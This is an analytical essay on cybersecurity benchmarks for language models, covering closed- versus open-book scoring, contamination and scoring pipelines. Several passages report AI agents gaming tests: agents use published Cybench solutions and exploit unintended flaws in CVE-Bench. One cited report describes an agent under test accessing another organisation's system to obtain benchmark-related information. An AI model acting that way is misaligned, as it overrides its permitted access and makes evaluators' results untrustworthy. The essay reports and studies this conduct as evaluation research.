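Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) used retrieval-augmented generation only to write the questions in *CyberMetric*. They gave GPT-3.5 passages from standards, books and research papers, and it wrote 10,000 questions with four options each. The tested models don't receive those passages. The researchers removed questions that made no sense without the source, such as those beginning "According to Figure 1".

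One question flagged during checking was which web server dominates the market. The answer key listed Apache, which was correct in 2015, but by 2024 the correct answer was Nginx. Some of the sources were up to ten years old. A model can answer this question only from memory or by guessing, and one with more recent knowledge would have been marked wrong.

Thirty people also took an 80-question version, which they were meant to answer without help. Two participants with no security experience scored 87.5% and 83.75%, and 92% of their wrong answers matched those of GPT-3.5, which they admitted using. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, which people and models can reach independently.

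Tihanyi and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mistral model check every question for errors in the answer key, and experts reviewed the questions these models flagged. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral's Mixtral then took the top three places on the 2,000-question version. The screening may have helped them, because a wrong answer in the key could have escaped review if all the checking models agreed with it.

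SecEval has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions in nine areas, according to *RedSage* (2026). One example asks which of four measures prevents a stack overflow, a type of memory error. A model can recall what each measure does or eliminate the ones that sound unrelated. Guessing is harder on the 927 questions with several correct options, because the model must choose exactly the right set.

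Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, collected 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions from examinations, books and a public contest. They used an OpenAI model to label each question "knowledge retention" or "logical reasoning", and it labelled 90.8% of the multiple-choice questions "knowledge retention". One "logical reasoning" question describes an organisation that shuts down a risky file-transfer service and asks what kind of risk treatment this is (risk avoidance). The question describes the situation, but answering it also requires the textbook definitions of avoidance, reduction, transfer and acceptance, which the model must supply from memory. A "logical reasoning" label therefore does not mean that the answer is in the supplied text.

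### Questions with a CVE description

CTIBench supplies a CVE description with each of its 1,000 questions on flaw types and 1,000 on severity. *CTIConnect* (2025) describes the benchmark's evaluation as closed-book because the models had no search tool, but that description does not fit these questions. It does fit the 2,500 multiple-choice questions, which draw on security frameworks and regulations such as the EU's data protection law, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025).

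One flaw-type question describes a "use-after-free" in the Linux kernel up to version 6.7.1. The model can read the flaw type in the description but has to remember that its number is CWE-416. It could also recognise the record from the version and component, or guess the number because use-after-free flaws are common in the kernel.

For severity questions, the model rates how an attack works and what damage it can do. The answer key can reward memory over reading, as in the question about CVE-2021-42141. The description mentions only denial of service, which affects availability. CISA's rating matches that description and gives a score of 7.5, but CTIBench uses the NVD's rating, which adds high damage to confidentiality and integrity and gives 9.8. A model that remembered the NVD entry would get full marks, while one that relied on the description would be 2.3 points off. In the 2026 audit,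 at least half of the models with readable answers gave the rating that matches the description.

CTIBench also includes 50 questions about which group carried out an attack. The model receives a report with the group's name replaced by a placeholder, so it cannot copy the answer and has to connect the methods in the report with what it remembers about known groups.

### What accompanies OmniVul's 23 kinds of question

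*OmniVul* (Kandalam, Duong and colleagues) contains 23 kinds of question about each of 2,000 Linux CVEs, including questions on the root cause, the privileges an attacker needs and the date of the fix. In the tests, every question came with the CVE identifier, file names, vulnerable code and web search results. The prompt also let the model use its wider knowledge of published CVEs. A correct root cause could therefore come from the code, a search result or memory.

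The question about which file contains the flaw is closer to a reading test, since the file names are in the prompt. Yet five models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 3.5 to 3.9 out of 5 on it, perhaps because some prompts listed several files. They averaged 1.2 to 1.6 on the date of the fix. The search results may not have contained the date, but the published scores don't show whether the search failed or the models misread the results.

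An earlier step in the same benchmark gives better evidence about memory. The models received vulnerable code and had to name its CVE identifier, with and without search results. The table shows how often their first choice was correct.

| Model | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 46.9% |
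| Llama 3.3 | 1.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.0% | 47.4% |

A correct answer without search results is strong evidence of recall, unless a comment in the code contains the identifier. With search results, the five models scored within eight points of each other. GPT-4o ran the searches for all of them, and much of the score depended on what it found.

Kandalam and colleagues also looked for leaks by asking GPT-4o about 50 less documented CVEs. It scored lower on these than on well-documented CVEs for ten of the 23 kinds of question and higher for the other thirteen. They conclude that any leakage is rare and minor. However, the main tests supplied search results for these questions, which could make up for what the model didn't remember. The low identification scores support their conclusion better, though a model can remember a fix without remembering the CVE's number.

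### How much the settings change a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models specialised in security. The researchers examined nine settings:

- the wording of the prompt
- the chat format
- how randomly the model chooses each token
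- the maximum length of an answer
- any text that makes the model stop
- the rule for finding the answer in the output
- the marking rule
- whether unreadable answers count
- how scores are combined

The audit changed one setting at a time where possible. Some of the largest effects were unrelated to security knowledge. With CyberMetric's prompt, which ended with the sample answer "ANSWER: X", Cisco's Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, compared with 85.2% under the audit's standard settings. SecEval limited answers to five tokens, below the minimum that GPT-5.4's online service accepted, so every request failed. The marking program then counted stray letters in the error messages as answers and gave GPT-5.4 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

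On CTIBench's flaw-type task, Google's Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were correct. The original scoring excluded unreadable answers, so the reported score was 100%. The score is 0.2% when every question is counted. With the standard settings, the model scored 70.9%.

The next table compares each benchmark's original settings with the standard ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the models stayed in the same order, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

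| Benchmark | Questions | Average, original settings | Average, standard settings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 500 | 59.4% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 75.2% | 84.6% | 0.71 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 72.7% | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| CTIBench | 4,610 | 45.7% | 47.0% | 0.64 |
| SecBench | 661 | 59.8% | 81.9% | 0.50 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 48.0% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 39.3% | 71.4% | 0.03 |
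| MMLU, computer security | 100 | 68.8% | 83.0% | −0.47 |

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved more than one place, although its SecEval score rose by more than 80 points. Many effects were much smaller. The median change was 1.3 points for the eight models affected by the rule for finding answers.

The standard settings rely on choices that other researchers might make differently. GPT-5.4 marked the answers and was also one of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked most of the other models' answers and gave the same mark 99.6% of the time, so bias in the marking is unlikely to explain the results.

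### Small gaps between closed-book and open-book scores

Test settings can create a gap between closed-book and open-book scores if they affect the two conditions differently. Suppose a model is given 100 questions without the CVE record. It responds to 90 with a full sentence saying it does not know, and answers eight of the other ten correctly. Its closed-book score is 80% if the marking program ignores the full sentences because it cannot read them, and 8% if every question counts. If the model then answers 85 of the 100 questions correctly with the record, the measured benefit of reading is 5 points under the first rule and 77 under the second.

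Chance matters too. Let *x* be the share of questions that a model gets right only with the record, *y* the share it gets right only without it, and *n* the number of questions. The gap is *x* − *y*, and its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²) / *n*].

If supplying the record corrects 8% of the answers on a 500-question test and makes another 5% wrong, the net gain is 3 points with a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is compatible with no benefit. The formula also leaves out random variation between runs of the same model, which Tihanyi and colleagues put at up to 3 or 4 points on CyberMetric. Berriche and colleagues did not measure this variation.

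Researchers need to repeat runs with identical settings before they interpret a gap of a few points between conditions as evidence about memory. Large gaps are more convincing, but only if researchers also report how many answers were unreadable in each condition.

The released code for RedSage-Bench leaves unclear whether the model should receive supporting text, because its `include_context` setting has different values in different places. The audit turned the setting off but did not measure its effect. If the setting adds a source passage, as its name suggests, one team could report a closed-book score and another an open-book score under the same benchmark name.

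### Why one "security knowledge" score hides different abilities

One model can score higher on questions that test memory while another scores higher on classifying supplied text. With the audit's standard settings, GPT-5.4 scored 78.5% on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions and RedSage-Qwen3, a small security model, scored 65.2%. On the task that supplies a CVE description and asks for the flaw type (its CWE label), RedSage-Qwen3 scored 75.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 74.2%. A reader who saw only each model's average would not know that GPT-5.4's large lead disappeared when the models had a description to classify. RedSage-Qwen3 may have learned which CWE labels usually go with which wording, so its score does not prove that it reads better.

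The mix of questions in a benchmark also determines what its total score measures. Berriche and colleagues used four models to classify a sample of the questions and found that more than 95% of those in CyberMetric and SecBench were about knowledge. They report that more than 95% of AthenaBench is analytical. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own count, in which 3,000 of AthenaBench's 8,100 questions are in its knowledge test.

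They also argue that most of the 23 tasks measure the same broad ability, because one statistical factor explains 95% of the variation in the scores. However, they describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns. That calculation would mainly show that the same tasks are hard for every model, not that the same models do best on every task. In the published scores, the correlation across models between SecBench and CTIBench's flaw-type task is about 0.34. RedSage-Qwen3 ranked first of the ten models on flaw types and eighth on SecBench.

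### What authors disclose about dates, overlap and public release

Benchmark authors usually describe where their questions came from, but this rarely shows whether a model has already learned the answers. Jing and colleagues checked the contest questions for duplicates, but that check doesn't show whether the questions were in a model's training data. Kandalam and colleagues acknowledge that training data may include patches and blog posts about their CVEs, but they do not separate the results by training cutoff. The 100 CVEs they checked by hand date from 2007 to 2024, so the models could have learned about many of them.

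Berriche and colleagues checked 72 technical settings and found that, for 44 of them, the documentation either gave no value or contradicted the released code.

*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the most detailed checks for overlap between training data and benchmarks. Before training their security models, the team removed the CVE records used in CTIBench's flaw-type and severity tasks, as well as text that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark question or answer. These checks cover only the data the team added, and the Qwen models they started from may already have learned the same records.

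Only 3,000 of SecBench's reported 47,910 questions are public, of which 2,730 are multiple-choice and 270 are short-answer. The audit used only the 661 public questions in English, all multiple-choice. Because the public questions can be collected as training data, a later model's high score on them could partly reflect answers it saw in training.

The unpublished questions are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot check them or reproduce the full score. This matters because most of SecBench's authors work for Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Turbo model came first on the multiple-choice questions with 94.3%, though that result is not evidence of a leak. Keeping questions private also offers limited protection when they come from existing examinations and books, which may already be in the training data. If the public questions were a random sample, Jing and colleagues could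 look for leaks by checking whether newer models do better on them than on the private ones.

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reports that AthenaBench, which extends CTIBench, removes duplicate CVE and CWE items and keeps adding new material from live sources, including the NVD. This makes it easier to test models on CVEs published after their training cutoffs, but scores from different dates will be comparable only if researchers keep and name each version of the questions.

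## What does the distinction show about a model in use?

When a model can search for vulnerability records, its closed-book score is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. A low score may not matter if the search finds the right record, and a model with a high score may still misread new records. Search also makes testing harder, because a model may find a test's answers online. In a 2025 study, this could have happened on about 3% of the questions in a difficult general exam. In security tests, agents (models that use tools over many steps) have done better when given a vulnerability's description, but the description does more than supply facts the model doesn't remember.

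### Search can make up for a weak memory

Let *f* be the share of questions for which the search finds the right record, *d* the model's accuracy when it has that record, and *a* its closed-book accuracy. If the model falls back on memory whenever the search fails, its accuracy in use is

*fd* + (1 − *f*)*a*.

Suppose the search finds the right record 90% of the time. A model with a closed-book score of 15% that reads records with 95% accuracy gets 87% of the answers right. A model with a much better memory, scoring 60% closed-book, gets only 78% right if it reads with 80% accuracy. For vulnerabilities from after the training cutoff, both closed-book scores are close to zero, and the overall scores fall to about 86% and 72%.

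The formula probably overestimates accuracy when the search fails. A failed search often returns a record for a different vulnerability, and a model may follow that record even if it remembers the right one. Obscure vulnerabilities are also likely to be harder to find and to remember, so *a* may be lower for the questions on which the search fails.

### Finding the test's answers online

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns material derived from the test, such as a copy of the questions and answers. Unlike training data contamination, it can affect a test written after the model's release.

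*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company Scale AI, examined whether three search agents from Perplexity found copies of a test online while answering its questions. The tests were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects, and two more general tests, SimpleQA and GPQA. The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if a source appeared to be a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA.

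On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks raised an agent's overall HLE score by only about half a point. That is a small effect, but OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE at the time.

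The check was crude. For HLE, it flagged any source whose web address contained both "huggingface" and "hle", so it could have flagged a Hugging Face page with "athletes" in its address. It also missed copies on all other sites. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell too. The excluded pages may have contained more leaked answers, but they may also have contained legitimate information.

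Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the pages' content as well as their addresses. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and used another model to judge whether a retrieved page revealed the answer. The table combines the agent's scores with their counts of questions for which a page did so.

| Test | Questions | Answer found online | Score without search | Score with search |
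|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Search raised the MedXpertQA score by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary research. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right. If it would have scored 85% on them without the leaks, as it did on the other questions, the leaks added about 2 points to the overall score. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its overall score without search, they added about 5.

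Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, with the highest figure on HLE. That figure seems to be the difference between the score on all 149 questions and the score on those with no suspicious address. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the questions, which can account for at most 2 points. The rest could reflect undetected leaks or a difference in difficulty. Across the six tests, a suspicious address alone went with higher scores on four and lower scores on two, so address checks like the one Han and colleagues used call for caution.

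Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. These leaks could have raised its score only slightly, because it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

For vulnerability questions, whether a page counts as a leak depends on what the test measures. Finding the NVD entry is correct behaviour if the test measures how well an agent looks up a flaw's type, but the entry gives the answer away if the test measures whether the model can work out the type from code. If copies of the test were blocked, the agent could still find the public records.

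CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, has found direct evidence of search-time contamination in a security test. In late 2025, it searched its logs for cases in which agents had solved tasks in unintended ways. On Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, GPT-5 had used published solutions in three instances and o3 in one. CAISI found no such cases for the other models it checked. A model first searched the logs and people confirmed the cases, but this process may have missed some. The number of attempts varied between models, so the counts cannot be read as rates.

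Blocking the internet does not prevent every leak. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test accessed another organisation's system because that system held information related to the project behind the benchmark.

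### Agents with and without a vulnerability description

Some agent benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known vulnerability in an isolated copy of the software, with and without the vulnerability's published description. Researchers often call these the "one-day" and "zero-day" settings. The term "zero-day" can be misleading here, since a model may remember a vulnerability that the prompt does not describe.

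*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind, using 15 vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given each vulnerability's description, but only one (7%) without it. Its average success rate per attempt with the description was 40%. The other nine models exploited none with the description, so the researchers did not test those models without it.

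GPT-4 could not have recalled the records for most of the vulnerabilities it exploited. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after its training cutoff in November 2023, and it succeeded on nine of them. But the agent had web search in both conditions, and Fang and colleagues do not report what it found. Some of the 87% success rate may therefore come from published material other than the description.

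Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description had only told it which flaw to look for, GPT-4 should have exploited more of the five it identified by itself. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the details in the description also helped. The researchers noticed that without the description, the agent tended to settle on one type of flaw and not go back to consider others.

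Fang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the vulnerabilities from after the cutoff. That cannot be right, because 55.6% of the 11 in that group is about six, and GPT-4 identified only five vulnerabilities in total. Five out of nine is 55.6%, so they may have divided by nine instead of 11. If so, all five were newer than the cutoff, which is the opposite of what one would expect if GPT-4 had been remembering them.

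*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built from 40 critical web application vulnerabilities, selected from CVE records published in May and June 2024. The agent received the NVD description in one condition, and only the task and basic information about the application in the other. An automatic grader checked whether the agent had achieved any of eight outcomes. The researchers ran GPT-4o in three agent programs, five times per condition.

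The published success rates conflict. The results section gives best rates of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but the introduction gives 13% for runs with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which lists results from several CVE-Bench studies, attributes different figures to the original paper.

| Source of the figures | Vulnerabilities | Model | Without description | With description |
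|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues, results section | 40 | GPT-4o | 13% | 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues, as listed in *CyberEvolver* | 40 | GPT-4o | 10% | 12.5% |

On 40 vulnerabilities, the difference between 10% and 12.5% is one task. The description in CVE-Bench could therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on which figures are correct.

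One of the three agent programs did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had exploited easier flaws than the one described. The grader accepted these because it checked the outcome, not which flaw the agent had used. The two conditions therefore differed in the task as well as the information, because an agent without the description could succeed through any flaw in the application, while the description steered it towards one that might be harder.

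In its own version of CVE-Bench, CAISI found that several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, produced the required effect without using the intended vulnerability. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed some of these loopholes in an updated version, so older and newer scores are not directly comparable.

As in tests that supply a CVE record, the gap between results with and without the description reflects more than missing facts. The description also tells an agent that a flaw exists, which gives it a reason to keep trying, and narrows the search to one part of the program. If the agent has a search tool, it can also look up the product by name.

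### Models trained without certain knowledge

Most studies have to guess what a model learned in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) controlled the training text by training models from scratch with and without documents on certain hazardous topics in biology. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, those containing at least two terms from a list.

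Filtering lowered the models' scores on questions about those topics. The models did no better than chance on a version in which they could not compare the answer options. Their scores on general tests barely changed.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly on these questions closed-book but well when the prompt included the abstract. Because the models were designed to differ in their training data, this test gives much more direct evidence than a temporal split does that a model can lack certain knowledge and still use it when the prompt supplies it.

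The researchers asked for open-book questions that a non-expert could trivially answer from the abstract. The result therefore shows that the models could find and use a stated fact, but not that they could reason about it as well as a model that already knew the field. The filtered models had also kept most of their general biology knowledge, which presumably helped them understand the abstracts.

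O'Brien and colleagues also applied "circuit breaking", further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. The resulting models did badly even when the prompt included the abstract. A low open-book score can result from safety training, so it does not necessarily mean that a model reads poorly in general.

No published study appears to have trained a model without vulnerability records and then supplied them. Applying these findings to vulnerabilities is therefore an inference, though a plausible one for simple questions. A model that had never learned about CVE-2024-5756 but knew what SQL injection is could probably name the flaw from its description. If the filter had removed all writing about security, the model might not understand the description. The biology result is also less relevant to finding flaws in code, where the supplied text does not state the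 answer.

### Contamination checks in a 2026 system card

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, includes four tests of the ability to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Each test gives the model some help, but the kind of help varies.

| Test | What the model receives |
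|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version of a browser component and the fix |
| OSS-Fuzz | A starting point in a program, with no clues about the flaw |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier model had found |
| ExploitGym | The vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw |

Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench and 245 of 250 on Firefox 147. On OSS-Fuzz, it made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials. These rates come from different tasks, and only OSS-Fuzz requires the model to find a flaw without a specific clue.

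The security section describes several measures against unintended solutions. In ExploitGym, for example, a model checks that each success used the intended vulnerability, although it is the same model that is being tested. The section describes no check for whether the model had learned the vulnerabilities, their fixes or published exploits in training. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, and the ExploitBench vulnerabilities date from 2024 onwards, so it could have learned about many of them.

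Such knowledge would help more on some tests than on others. On ExploitBench, remembering the fix would help little because the model already has it, but remembering a published exploit could help a lot. On OSS-Fuzz, even remembering where the flaw is could help, because the test gives no clue to its location.

Other sections of the same card are more explicit about contamination. For HLE with web search, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript, and marked an answer as wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. For a set of mathematics problems from June 2026, Anthropic warns that the training data may include some of the source papers and says it has not checked.

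Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers contamination of general benchmarks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of third-party notes on the card, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each solution on the programming test SWE-bench with the reference fix and rate how likely the solution was to have been memorised. This comparison is harder for exploits, because a vulnerability may have several published exploits or none.

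On its security research site, Anthropic quotes Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's authors, who writes that in one of the benchmark's tasks, Mythos Preview used a technique for which no public information was available. This is good evidence that the model did not simply recall a published solution to that task, but it covers only one case and depends on how well Lee knows the public material.

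### What each kind of score is good for

The main argument for closed-book scores is that they show what a model can answer without tools. This matters when the model runs on a network with no internet access, or when a search fails. It also matters for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the knowledge in them after release. Access to documents is easier to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company could give a model access to a sensitive database only when it is working for trusted users.

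Closed-book tests can also show whether a model recognises when it needs to look something up. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more wrong answers. A search tool will not correct a wrong answer if the model is so confident that it doesn't search.

Open-book scores better reflect ordinary use, since an analyst who asks about a new vulnerability will usually have the record or a way to find it. They also measure an ability that remains useful after the training cutoff. Han and colleagues therefore warn against using tests designed for models without search in place of tests of models that have it.

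An open-book test that always supplies the right record doesn't test the search, where systems often fail. Testing on the live web includes the search, but it risks leaks, and results can change as pages appear and disappear. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. That makes comparisons fairer and easier to repeat, but for vulnerability questions researchers would have to keep adding new records.
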